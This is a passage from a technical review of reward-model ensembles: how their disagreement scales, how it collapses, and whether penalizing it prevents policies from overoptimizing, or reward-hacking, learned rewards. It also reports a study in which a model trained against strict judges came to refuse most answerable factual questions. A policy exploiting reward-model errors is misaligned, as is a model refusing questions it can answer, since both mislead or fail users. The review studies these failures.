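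Both studies measure calibration on existing responses, and neither optimizes a policy against its reward models. *RewardUQ* omits this step to evaluate the uncertainty estimates separately from the complications of reinforcement learning. Calibration could be worse on the high-reward responses that an optimizer selects.

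## Do members stop disagreeing as models grow?

Larger reward models usually predict preferences better, so developers tend to build ensembles from the largest backbones they can afford. *RewardUQ* reports diminishing returns from larger backbones. One possible reason is that networks trained on the same data agree more as they grow, even on wrong answers. Kirsch calls this loss of disagreement epistemic uncertainty collapse, and it happens even though the members have learned nothing new about unfamiliar inputs.

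### Averages disagree less than individuals

Kirsch's argument starts with an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. Return to the two proofs, and suppose that a network trained from a random starting point outputs either 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance. The variance between networks is 0.16. Now let each member be the average of $M$ such networks. If the networks are independent,

$$\mathrm{Var}[\bar p] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[p]}{M}.$$

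With $M = 64$, the variance between members falls to 0.0025, and the standard deviation falls from 0.4 to 0.05. Nearly every member now outputs something close to 0.5, as it would for the two birthday greetings. The total variance of the label is still 0.25, but the standard identity now classifies 0.2475 of it as aleatoric, up from 0.09, even though no labels have been added. The networks inside each member still disagree, but averaging their outputs hides the disagreement.

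In Kirsch's regression problem with four data points, ten ensemble members, each an average of between 1 and 64 networks, disagreed less as the number of networks per member grew, even far from the data. Random forests, which average decision trees, showed the same effect, so it is not limited to neural networks. Kirsch also split 24 image classifiers into groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. Larger groups disagreed less with one another about photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, and their disagreement was slightly worse at distinguishing those photographs from familiar images.

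The hypothesis is that a single wide network may act like an average of many smaller ones, because each layer adds up signals from many units. Two wide networks would then agree for the same reason that two large averages do. Kirsch also cites the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which, under suitable conditions, training leads to the same function from any random start.

### Wider networks and hidden sub-models

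To test this, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, and made their hidden layers up to 128 times wider. Accuracy barely changed. The table compares disagreement on the digits with disagreement on Fashion-MNIST, clothing pictures the networks never saw in training. The last column gives the chance that a random clothing picture causes more disagreement than a random digit.

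| Width | Extra disagreement on clothing | Chance of ranking clothing higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.188 | 82.4% |
| 4× | 0.169 | 84.0% |
| 32× | 0.099 | 84.7% |
| 128× | 0.100 | 84.8% |

The extra disagreement fell by almost half but separated the two kinds of picture slightly better. A similar change in reward models would do little harm to the choice of which comparisons to label, but it would weaken a penalty on disagreement unless the developer raised the penalty's coefficient to match.

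Kirsch then looked for the hidden sub-models in one wide MNIST network by training ten masks, each of which kept some of the weights and removed the rest. He trained the masks to have low loss on the digits and to differ from each other as much as possible. The ten sub-networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained full-width networks. In large pretrained image models, he removed the final averaging step and treated the predictions for different parts of an image as members. The disagreement among these members was often better at identifying likely mistakes, but the probabilities were less well calibrated.

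These experiments support the collapse more strongly than they support implicit averaging as its mechanism. The objective rewards the masks for differing, so optimizing it may create some of the diversity instead of revealing what was already there. Kirsch accepts that the results are consistent with implicit averaging but do not prove it.

### The error that members share

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) ask how much of a model's error an ensemble can detect. Their models predict the next token, but the same mathematics applies to preferences.

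Let $q_s(y)$ be the probability that member $s$ of $S$ gives to outcome $y$. They pool the members by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities and rescaling:

$$q_{\text{pool}}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s}\log q_s(y)\Big), \qquad Z = \sum_y \exp\Big(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s}\log q_s(y)\Big).$$

For reward models, this amounts to averaging the members' reward gaps and applying the sigmoid. Taking logarithms gives

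$$-\log q_{\text{pool}}(y) = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_s \log q_s(y) + \log Z.$$

The left side is the pool's loss, and the first term on the right is the members' average loss. $Z$ is at most 1, so pooling lowers the loss by $-\log Z$, or leaves it unchanged if the members agree. This reduction is the spread, and it does not depend on which outcome occurred, so a developer can compute it without labels.

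Even a perfect predictor has some loss, because the outcome is partly random. Call this irreducible loss $E$, the members' average loss $\bar L$ and the pool's loss $L_{\text{pool}}$. Then

$$\underbrace{\bar L - E}_{\text{reducible loss}} = \underbrace{\bar L - L_{\text{pool}}}_{\text{spread}} + \underbrace{L_{\text{pool}} - E}_{\text{shared error}}.$$

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the spread between members the visible part of epistemic uncertainty and the members' shared error the invisible part. The table shows both parts for two members, assuming that 90 percent of people would prefer the first proof.

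| Comparison | Members' probabilities | People preferring the first | Average loss | Irreducible loss | Spread | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs, members disagree | 0.9 and 0.1 | 90% | 1.204 | 0.325 | 0.511 | 0.368 |
| Proofs, members agree | 0.5 and 0.5 | 90% | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.368 |
| Greetings | 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |

The members' outputs are identical within each of the last two rows, so any measure of disagreement would be the same for both, even though the members are badly wrong on the proofs and exactly right on the greetings.

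### How fast spread falls with size

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues computed the spread for 72 ensembles of public language models, the largest being a pair with 671 billion parameters each. The test text came from an August 2026 crawl of the web, which reduces the chance that the models had trained on it. They multiplied each spread by $S/(S-1)$, because small ensembles understate it. Within each family of models, the spread roughly followed a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

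$$\text{spread} \propto N^{-\gamma}.$$

| Family | Members | Parameters per member | $\gamma$ | Fall in spread for ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 6 to 10 random seeds | 14 million to 405 million | 0.138 | 27% |
| DataDecide, C4 text | 3 random seeds | 76 million to 1.3 billion | 0.162 | 31% |
| DataDecide, Dolma text | 3 random seeds | 191 million to 1.3 billion | 0.152 | 30% |
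| Delphi | 3 random seeds | 447 million to 9.7 billion | 0.200 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 | 1 model of each generation | 0.5 billion to 15 billion | 0.118 | 24% |

So members still disagree as models grow, but less. The exponents are approximate. The Pythia exponent rises to 0.20 if the fit leaves out the two smallest sizes, and the Qwen pairs differ in training data and method as well as random seed.

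The decline is slow partly because disagreement persists on hard tokens. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues sorted tokens by how uncertain another model was about them, disagreement fell quickly on easy tokens as models grew, but much more slowly on hard ones. More training text made little difference after an early phase. In the regression examples, by contrast, the posterior variance keeps shrinking as observations accumulate.

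### Why the visible share can still grow

The visible share is the spread divided by the reducible loss, so it can grow while the spread shrinks if the reducible loss shrinks faster. Between the smallest and largest Delphi models, the spread fell 48 percent, from 0.0309 to 0.0162 nats per byte. (A nat is the natural-logarithm unit of loss.) The members' average loss fell from 0.665 to 0.446. If the irreducible loss is 0.334, the reducible loss fell 66 percent and the visible share rose from 9.3 to 14.4 percent.

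That conclusion depends on the irreducible loss, which nobody can measure directly. It cannot exceed the lowest loss that any model has achieved on the same text, and the best model that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested reached 0.334. Fitting power laws to all the families gave a best estimate of 0.317 and a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. The next table shows the Delphi shares recalculated under different assumptions.

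| Assumed irreducible loss | Visible share at 447 million parameters | Visible share at 9.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.204 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.317 | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |

The visible share grows with model size for any irreducible loss above about 0.204, so the trend's direction is fairly certain even though its steepness is unclear. Even under the most favourable assumption, about 86 percent of the largest models' reducible loss is error that the members share. With the best estimate of the irreducible loss, extrapolating to a trillion parameters gives visible shares of 17 to 33 percent for the public families. Anyone who treated an ensemble's spread as its whole epistemic uncertainty would still be far too confident.

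Spread may still become better at locating errors as models grow. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated each model's error at individual positions in a text by treating a stronger model's predictions as the truth. Spread explained 54 percent of the variation in error for the largest Qwen pair, compared with 10 percent for the entropy of a single model's prediction. For the largest Pythia ensemble, the figures were 35 and 27 percent. In the researchers' own small models, which read text one byte at a time, entropy predicted error better at every size. The method misses any mistake that the stronger model also makes.

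### Two models or one larger model?

If a developer can afford to train and run $2N$ parameters, one option is a pair of models with $N$ parameters each, and the other is a single model with $2N$. Suppose both options use the same training data, and the loss above its floor follows $aN^{-\alpha}$. Doubling the size then lowers the loss by $a(1-2^{-\alpha})N^{-\alpha}$. Pooling the pair lowers it by the spread, $\tfrac{c}{2}N^{-\gamma}$, where $c$ is the constant in the spread law. The pair wins when

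$$N > \left[\frac{2a\,(1-2^{-\alpha})}{c}\right]^{1/(\alpha-\gamma)}.$$

If the fitted laws continue to hold, the pair must eventually perform better, because $\alpha$ is larger than $\gamma$. But the two exponents are close, so the power $1/(\alpha-\gamma)$ is large and magnifies small errors. For Pythia it is about 19, so a 10 percent error in $a/c$ changes the threshold sixfold. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that Pythia's threshold is between 3 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters per member.

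In measurements on ordinary web text, most ensembles still lost to the larger model. In one close case, a pair of DataDecide models with 371 million parameters each won by 0.0056 nats per byte against a single 759-million-parameter model trained on the same amount of text. The pair tied with a 598-million-parameter model that was trained on more text, using the same total training compute as the pair. Ensembles did better on chess games, chemical formulas and other specialized text, where members disagreed more.

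Ensembles have a clearer advantage when data are scarce, because a larger model overfits when trained many times on the same text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates that, with 200 million tokens of text and unlimited computing power, adding members leads to a lower final loss than enlarging a single well-regularized model. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026), Baron, Berman and colleagues used 100 million tokens. Under an earlier recipe without ensembles, the loss fell to 3.35 nats per token, then rose with more computation. Better-tuned settings and additional members brought it below 3.20.

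Preference data sets are roughly this size, so a reward model may also gain more accuracy from extra ensemble members than from extra parameters. That gain would come from averaging, however, and the members' disagreement could still predict their errors poorly.

### What members lose by sharing their training

A cheaper alternative to pretraining several models is to train one model part of the way, copy it, and let the copies finish separately. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this with their byte-level models. Each copy saw the same remaining text in a different order, and training updated all its weights. If $b$ is the amount of text before the split and $T$ the total, the lost share of the spread, compared with two fully independent models, was approximately

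$$\text{lost share} = 0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}.$$

The law gives the losses on recent web text. The last column gives the range measured on another set of web text, for five model sizes from 2.7 million to 170 million parameters.

| Training shared before the split | Loss of spread according to the law | Measured range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% | 5–10% |
| 2.5% | 17% | 12–17% |
| 12.5% | 34% | 30–34% |
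| 50% | 63% | not tested |
| 62.5% | 70% | 62–75% |
| 90% | 82% | not tested |

The exponent is close to one half, so sharing even an eighth of the training removes a third of the spread. Splitting a pair halfway through training saves a quarter of the training the pair needs, but removes nearly two thirds of the spread.

For the latest split, the spread depended only weakly on model size, with an exponent of 0.039 compared with 0.134 for independent models. Copies of a small model and copies of a large one disagreed by similar, small amounts. If reward models behave the same way, a finetune ensemble's shared history limits its disagreement more than backbone size does.

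LoRA adapters reduced the spread further. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze the weights of the model 62.5 percent of the way through its training, then trained two separate adapters on the remaining text. The adapter pairs had between a quarter and a half of the spread of copies trained from the same point with all their weights updated, or about 9 to 18 percent of the spread of independent models. Raising the adapters' rank to half the width of the network did not close the gap. Low rank may not explain the whole difference, because the adapters also used different optimizer settings from the full copies, and the researchers tuned the learning rate only on the smallest model.

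### Rewarding members for disagreeing

A developer could try to restore the lost diversity by adding a term to the training loss that rewards disagreement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did this for one of two copies after the 62.5 percent split, with the other copy trained as usual. The results for a model of 2.8 million parameters are typical, in thousandths of a bit per byte:

| Pair | Average member loss | Spread | Pooled loss |
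|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary late split | 1,542.1 | 7.5 | 1,534.6 |
| Late split with reward for disagreement | 1,554.4 | 20.4 | 1,534.0 |
| Independent models | 1,542.1 | 30.3 | 1,511.8 |

The reward nearly tripled the spread but made the average member worse. Across four model sizes, the extra member loss cancelled between 93 and 106 percent of the extra spread. The copy had learned to differ from its partner's predictions even where those were good. Independent models had more spread than either late split, with no increase in member loss.

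The reward applied to the training text, where the data already support particular answers. Randomized prior functions add disagreement mainly on unfamiliar text, so this reward's failure is only weak evidence against them.

### Evidence from other architectures

In experiments outside language modelling, ensembles can collapse, but model size is not always the cause. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) that members disagreed less as vision transformers grew. In ResNets, an older type of image network, disagreement rose with size when the members came from a method that learns a Gaussian distribution over the weights, but not when they came from dropout. The trend therefore depends on both the network and how researchers generate the members.

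Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, trained image classifiers with 4 million to 41 million parameters. The epistemic share of the total predicted uncertainty fell to about 20 percent in the largest. This share differs from the visible share because it uses only the members' own outputs and includes no estimate of the true loss. They attribute part of the fall to a mathematical ceiling on the epistemic share. Suppose an ensemble's pooled probability for the less likely of two classes is 0.002. With five members, at most 22 percent of the total can count as epistemic under the entropy version of the split, whatever the members output. With fifty members, the ceiling is 55 percent. Larger classifiers are more confident, so the ceiling limits more of their predictions. Reward models often output probabilities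 much closer to 0.5, where the ceiling hardly matters.

Networks can also agree without being large. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, studied networks that make predictions for road maps, molecules and other graphs by passing information between neighbouring points. On classification tasks, a five-member ensemble gave the correct answers less than 1 percent more probability than a single network, compared with about 20 percent in classic image experiments. Averaging the members' weights generally made predictions worse, which indicates that the weights differed, but the members computed nearly the same function. Vieira and colleagues argue that the members have little room to diverge between the labelled points because they all fit those points and their predictions change little from one point to the next.

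*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an extreme case. Suppose the labels in one region depend on a single hidden coin flip, and all the training data come from another region where the coin has no effect. The best available prediction for the first region is 0.5. Networks that learn this prediction have zero disagreement there, although one label from that region would reveal the outcome of the flip. In Young's experiments, disagreement fell a thousandfold while the true uncertainty stayed the same.

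### What carries over to reward models

The spread and late-splitting laws come from next-token prediction, so applying them to reward models is an inference. Members of a finetune ensemble separate extremely late, sharing 99.97 percent of their training in the earlier Llama example. The late-splitting law cannot give a figure for this case because it predicts that members sharing 100 percent of their training would retain 14 percent of the spread, when they would be identical and retain none.

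It is still plausible that members disagree less as models grow. Gleave and Irving attributed the weak link between disagreement and error in their reward models to the shared pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that pretrain ensembles had an advantage in models of 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Rosso and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-2, a small language model, on two language tasks and estimated the uncertainty in its LoRA weights. The uncertainty stayed flat as they added fine-tuning data, probably because there was so much more pretraining data.

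The strongest reason for doubt is that reward modelling is a new task for a pretrained backbone. In the late-splitting experiments, the copies had already learned much of the task before they separated, whereas the members of a finetune ensemble learn the whole mapping from text to reward after separating. They could disagree about that mapping far more than the law suggests, although they would still start from the same representation of the text.

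New random heads add some variety, but perhaps not much. For a model that fits its training data exactly, Young derives the variance of the members' predictions on an input $x$ as

$$\alpha^2\,\|P_N x\|^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is now the scale of the random starting weights and $P_N x$ is the part of the input that lies in directions the training data leave undetermined. The true uncertainty does not appear in the formula. If the comparisons vary in every direction of a 4,096-number embedding, $P_N x$ is zero, and linear heads trained to convergence agree whatever their starting weights. Fine-tuning the whole backbone leaves many more directions undetermined. But those weights start from the same values in every member, so in this simplified setting they add no variance either.

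Prior functions are the most direct way to keep members disagreeing as models grow, because the developer sets their scale and the disagreement they add need not shrink as the backbone grows. None of the language-model ensembles that the spread law is based on used them. A direct test would train reward model ensembles on backbones of several sizes, with and without prior functions and with shared and separate pretraining. It would then measure both the spread and the shared error on comparisons that many people had judged.

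## Does penalizing disagreement prevent overoptimization?

Disagreement among ensemble members reflects only part of their error, but it could still be useful if it is large on the responses that optimization would otherwise exploit. To use it, a developer has to combine the members' rewards into a single reward that is lower when they disagree.

### Combining five scores into one

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_k$ of $k$ members:

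$$\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} r_i, \qquad \min_i r_i, \qquad \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2.$$

These are the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance. Other researchers subtract a multiple of the standard deviation instead. The table applies all four rules to two responses, with a weight of 0.5 for both penalties.

| Response | Members' rewards | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty | Standard deviation penalty |
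|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.00 | 2.97 |
| B | 6.0, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.22 | 2.50 |

The mean picks B, because one member's 6.0 outweighs the other four scores. The minimum and both penalties pick A.

Taking the minimum reward across the ensemble requires no coefficient to tune, but it penalizes disagreement more heavily as the ensemble grows. If the members' rewards are Gaussian, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below.

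The variance penalty does not depend on the direction of the disagreement. A response with scores of 0.4, 3.9, 3.9, 3.9 and 3.9 has the same mean and variance as B, so it also gets 2.22, although four of the five members rate it above A. The developer also has to choose a new weight if the units of the reward change, because doubling every reward doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. The standard deviation penalty avoids this problem.

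All the rules except the mean require the members' additive constants to match. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the minimum to rewards derived from fine-tuned language models, but first subtracts each member's average reward on other responses to the same prompt.

### The first large test

Coste and colleagues used the gold-reward test bed of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They trained reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters on the gold model's preferences between paired responses to 46,000 prompts. In half the experiments, they flipped 25 percent of the preference labels to simulate disagreement between people.

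Each was a finetune ensemble of five members, with no bootstrapping and no random priors.

For best-of-n, Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt, a KL divergence of 8.4. With 44-million-weight reward models, all three rules raised the final gold reward above the single-model average, by about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

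A developer could not have avoided overoptimization by choosing the ensemble member with the lowest validation loss. The member with the highest loss did not overoptimize, while some with lower losses did.

### Reinforcement learning still needs a KL penalty

Coste and colleagues also trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented overoptimization with no notable loss of gold reward. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization took a KL penalty 20 times stronger, and the final gold reward was much lower.

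The variance penalty seems to work by largely preventing the policy from moving towards responses on which the ensemble members disagree. With noisy labels, optimizing the mean increased the variance between members about 2.5 times during training. With a variance penalty of weight 0.1, the variance rose by only about 20 percent.

The results did not depend much on the penalty's weight. Ensembles of four members did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but a fifth member added little. Accurate variance estimates require far more members, so a rough estimate seems to be enough for this purpose.

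### How much of the gain comes from averaging?

Averaging helps even if the developer never looks at the disagreement. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a bound on how far best-of-n overstates quality. If the errors have variance $v$ and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the selected response's reward exceeds its true quality by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log n}$$

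on average, apart from any offset shared by all responses to the prompt. With 12,500 samples, this is 4.3 standard deviations of a single reward model's error. Averaging five members with independent errors divides $v$ by five and lowers the bound to 1.9 of the same standard deviations. Real members share some of their errors, so they gain less.

We can use Coste and colleagues' win rates to separate this gain from the effect of the penalty. A win rate is the percentage of prompts on which the gold model scores the ensemble's response higher than a single reward model's, so 50 means no gain. Win rates are easier to interpret than a percentage increase in reward, which depends on where the reward scale's zero is. The results below all use noisy labels, and the variance penalty has a weight of 0.5.

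| Optimization | Weights per member | Mean | With variance penalty | Gain from averaging | Further gain from penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7 million | 57.7 | 61.3 | 7.7 | 3.6 |
| Best-of-n | 44 million | 57.8 | 58.2 | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| Best-of-n | 1.3 billion | 72.3 | 73.8 | 22.3 | 1.5 |
| PPO | 7 million | 50.8 | 59.0 | 0.8 | 8.2 |
| PPO | 1.3 billion | 56.2 | 63.1 | 6.2 | 6.9 |

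Averaging accounts for most of the gain under best-of-n, but the disagreement penalty accounts for at least half of it under PPO. This is probably because best-of-n can only choose among responses the original policy already produces, while PPO can train the policy to write text it would almost never have written before.

### What a simulated judge can and cannot show

Best-of-n alone required gold scores for 12.5 million responses, far more than people could have judged. With those scores, the researchers could see exactly when optimization began to do harm.

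The simulation leaves out systematic human error. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, and random flips tend to cancel out over many similar comparisons. If people consistently prefer longer responses, their errors do not cancel out, and a gold model trained on their choices would score longer responses higher. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data, and their results were less favourable to ensembles.

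A gold model may also miss factual errors. In one of Coste and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks for the airport closest to Seattle. The policy trained with the variance penalty places Seattle-Tacoma airport about 70 miles east of the city, and the policy trained on the ensemble's minimum reward places it about 43 miles away. Both are wrong, since the airport is about 14 miles south of Seattle. As Coste and colleagues point out, though, both responses are more readable than the repetitive one from the policy trained on a single reward model.

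### Training LoRA adapters to differ

Members fine-tuned from the same model may be too similar for a penalty to work well. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai and colleagues addressed this by adding a diversity term to the training loss of a five-member LoRA ensemble. They stacked the members' $A$ matrices, one of the two thin matrices in each adapter, into a single matrix and maximized

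$$\frac{\|A\|_*}{\|A\|_F}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values, and the denominator is the square root of the sum of their squares. For two adapters of rank 1, the ratio is 1 if their rows are identical and 1.41 if the rows are perpendicular and equally long. Maximizing the ratio pushes the adapters to use different features of the text.

Zhai and colleagues then penalized the standard deviation of the ensemble members' rewards. They tested this on Reddit summaries, using a policy with 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model with 6 billion. Optimizing the mean reward of the diverse ensemble still led to clear overoptimization, but adding the penalty eliminated it in an experiment with four random seeds. Both versions used the same kind of ensemble, so the comparison isolates the effect of the penalty.

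The evidence for the diversity term is weaker. With ordinary LoRA adapters, disagreement rose quickly early in training, which made it hard to tell good responses from overoptimized ones. With the diversity term, disagreement rose gradually as the policy moved away from its starting point. Adding the term raised accuracy on human preference data from 71 to 72 percent for 7-billion-parameter reward models, but did not change it for the smaller ones on the summaries.

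Disagreement in this ensemble is also further from Bayesian posterior uncertainty than in most ensembles. The loss uses only the members' average reward gap, so two members with gaps of 5 and −3 fit a comparison as well as two with gaps of 1 and 1. Members can therefore disagree strongly even on the training data. The penalty still worked, which suggests that it depends more on disagreement rising on bad responses than on accurate posterior samples.

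### One principle behind the rules

Hahami and colleagues derive all three of Coste and colleagues' rules from one argument. Let $p$ be the distribution of possible rewards for a response. An adversary may replace $p$ with another distribution $Q$ to make the expected reward as low as possible, but pays a cost of $\beta$ times the KL divergence between them. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

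$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p)\Big\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

If $p$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the adversary's best choice is to lower the mean by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and leave the variance unchanged. This costs $\sigma^2/2\beta$, so the effective reward is

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

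This is the variance penalty with a weight of $1/2\beta$. For any distribution, a very large $\beta$ keeps the adversary from shifting the probabilities, so the effective reward becomes the mean. For an ensemble's scores, a $\beta$ close to zero lets the adversary put all the probability on the lowest score, so the effective reward becomes the minimum.

The Gaussian formula can be very inaccurate when the ensemble has few members. The table compares it with the exact formula for response B, treating the five scores as equally likely.

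| $\beta$ | Penalty weight | B, exact formula | B, Gaussian formula | A, either formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 3.11 | 3.10 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 2.22 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2.52 | −6.60 | 2.98 |

At $\beta = 1$, the Gaussian formula already gives B a value below its lowest score of 2.5, although no weighted average of the five scores can be that low, and the result is even less reasonable at $\beta = 0.1$.

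Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ for the adversary and the policy's KL penalty, but acknowledge that the two can differ. With a shared $\beta$, a KL coefficient of 0.01 in Coste and colleagues' PPO experiments would imply a variance weight of 50, a hundred times the 0.5 they used. The theory therefore explains the form of the variance penalty better than its size. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen weight may compensate for poor calibration, but ran no training experiments to test this.

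### Caution, optimism or neither?

The same framework can reward uncertainty. Suppose $e^{r/\beta}$ is proportional to the probability that a response is the best choice. Averaging this probability over the possible rewards gives an effective reward of $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which for a Gaussian is $\mu + \sigma^2/2\beta$. Hahami and colleagues recommend this version only when robustness is not a concern. Rewarding uncertainty suits a learner that can try uncertain responses and correct its mistakes with new labels. A policy trained against a fixed reward model gets no such correction, and optimization pushes it toward the reward model's errors, so caution is more appropriate.

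A developer who simply wants the highest expected quality needs neither adjustment. Averaging the policy's expected reward over the posterior gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\mu(x,y)\big],$$

which does not contain the variance. If the members were exact draws from the right posterior, their mean would be the best reward to optimize (apart from sampling noise), and a penalty would lower the expected quality. This holds even after selecting the response with the highest mean, because a correct posterior mean already allows for the chance that a high estimate is a mistake.

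Penalizing disagreement can help for two reasons. The developer may accept lower average quality in exchange for fewer bad outcomes, or the ensemble's mean reward may be too high where its members disagree. Coste and colleagues' PPO results suggest the second reason, since the penalty improved typical quality and not just the worst cases. Their ensemble members had no random priors and started from the same backbone, so there was little reason to expect the ensemble's mean to be a true posterior mean.

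### Weighting the KL penalty by variance

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the reward unchanged and make it more costly for the policy to move towards uncertain responses. They multiply each response's KL term by the variance of its reward:

$$\hat R(x,y) - \beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Maximizing the average of this expression over the policy's responses gives

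$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\hat R(x,y) - \nu}{\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)} - 1\Big),$$

where $\nu$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. (The paper prints a version without $\nu$, which is exact only if all the variances are equal.) As one response's variance grows, its probability approaches $1/e$, or 37 percent, of its starting value, whatever its reward. Subtracting the variance from the reward would push the probability towards zero. The weighted KL penalty is therefore gentler on good responses that happen to be unfamiliar.

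In their main experiment, Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 small GPT-2 policies with ordinary PPO and another 80 with the weighted penalty. The reward was the mean of ten reward models based on Gemma 2B, and a larger reward model based on Llama 3 8B supplied the true reward. The average true reward was 0.31 with ordinary PPO and 0.34 with the penalty, a difference small enough to be chance. But caution can also help by lowering the risk of failure at the same average quality. With the penalty, the variance between policies fell from 0.076 to 0.012, and the share of policies that ended up worse than the starting model fell from 29 to 5 percent.

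Part of the effect may come from a stronger KL penalty overall. Ordinary PPO used a coefficient of 1 for every response, while the new method used the variance as the coefficient. In their earlier experiment with ten heads on Gemma, the same researchers measured average variances between 4 and 6. If the variances were similar here, the KL penalty was about five times as strong. A fairer comparison would use ordinary PPO with a constant coefficient equal to the average variance.

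Banerjee and colleagues also used three language models as judges, two versions of Gemini and one of DeepSeek. Each judge gave every response a range of scores, and PPO received a random score from that range. The risk of ending up worse than the starting model fell by 5 to 29 percentage points across six combinations of policy and judge. However, the researchers defined the true reward as the midpoint of the judge's range, so the test shows that the method copes with random noise around a correct judgement, but not what happens if the judge is wrong.

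### Tests on newer reward models and judges

More recent tests give less support to cautious rules. Afrin and Shihab compared six ways of combining five evaluator models to choose the best of 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Taking the mean selected a correct answer to 12 problems, and the best of the other rules, which included the minimum and an uncertainty penalty, did so for 13, a difference well within chance. Averaging the five evaluators selected correct answers more often than single evaluators did on average. The small model that wrote the answers got only 3 percent of them right, so the test had little power to detect differences between the rules.

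In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four widely used reward models, including two from the Skywork series. They ran each model four times per response with dropout. Averaging the four rewards did not improve accuracy on a benchmark where several answers to a question can be equally good. They then used the variance of the four rewards to sort responses into groups, and gave every response in a group the same reward.

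Training Llama 3.1 8B on these grouped rewards gave better results than training on the raw rewards in 10 of 24 comparisons and similar results in the other 14. With a reward model called GRM and a weak KL penalty, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 47.2 percent before training to 39.5 percent with the raw rewards, but only to 45.9 percent with the grouped rewards.

This success is not evidence for penalizing uncertainty. The method groups two responses if their rewards probably differ by less than a set amount, so a larger variance makes grouping less likely. Suppose two responses have the same average reward, and the method requires a probability of at least 0.8 that their rewards differ by less than 10 points. If both rewards have a standard deviation of 5, the probability is 0.84 and the responses share a group. If both have a standard deviation of 10, the probability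 falls to 0.52 and the responses go in different groups. The benefit probably comes from ignoring small differences in reward, which a policy could otherwise exploit.

Language models that act as judges can also make the opposite error and reject good answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer 98 percent of new questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly. A majority vote of five equally strict judges did little better, and the two models tested refused 85 and 95 percent of such questions. The judges mostly rejected the same answers, so a penalty on their disagreement would not have protected those answers.

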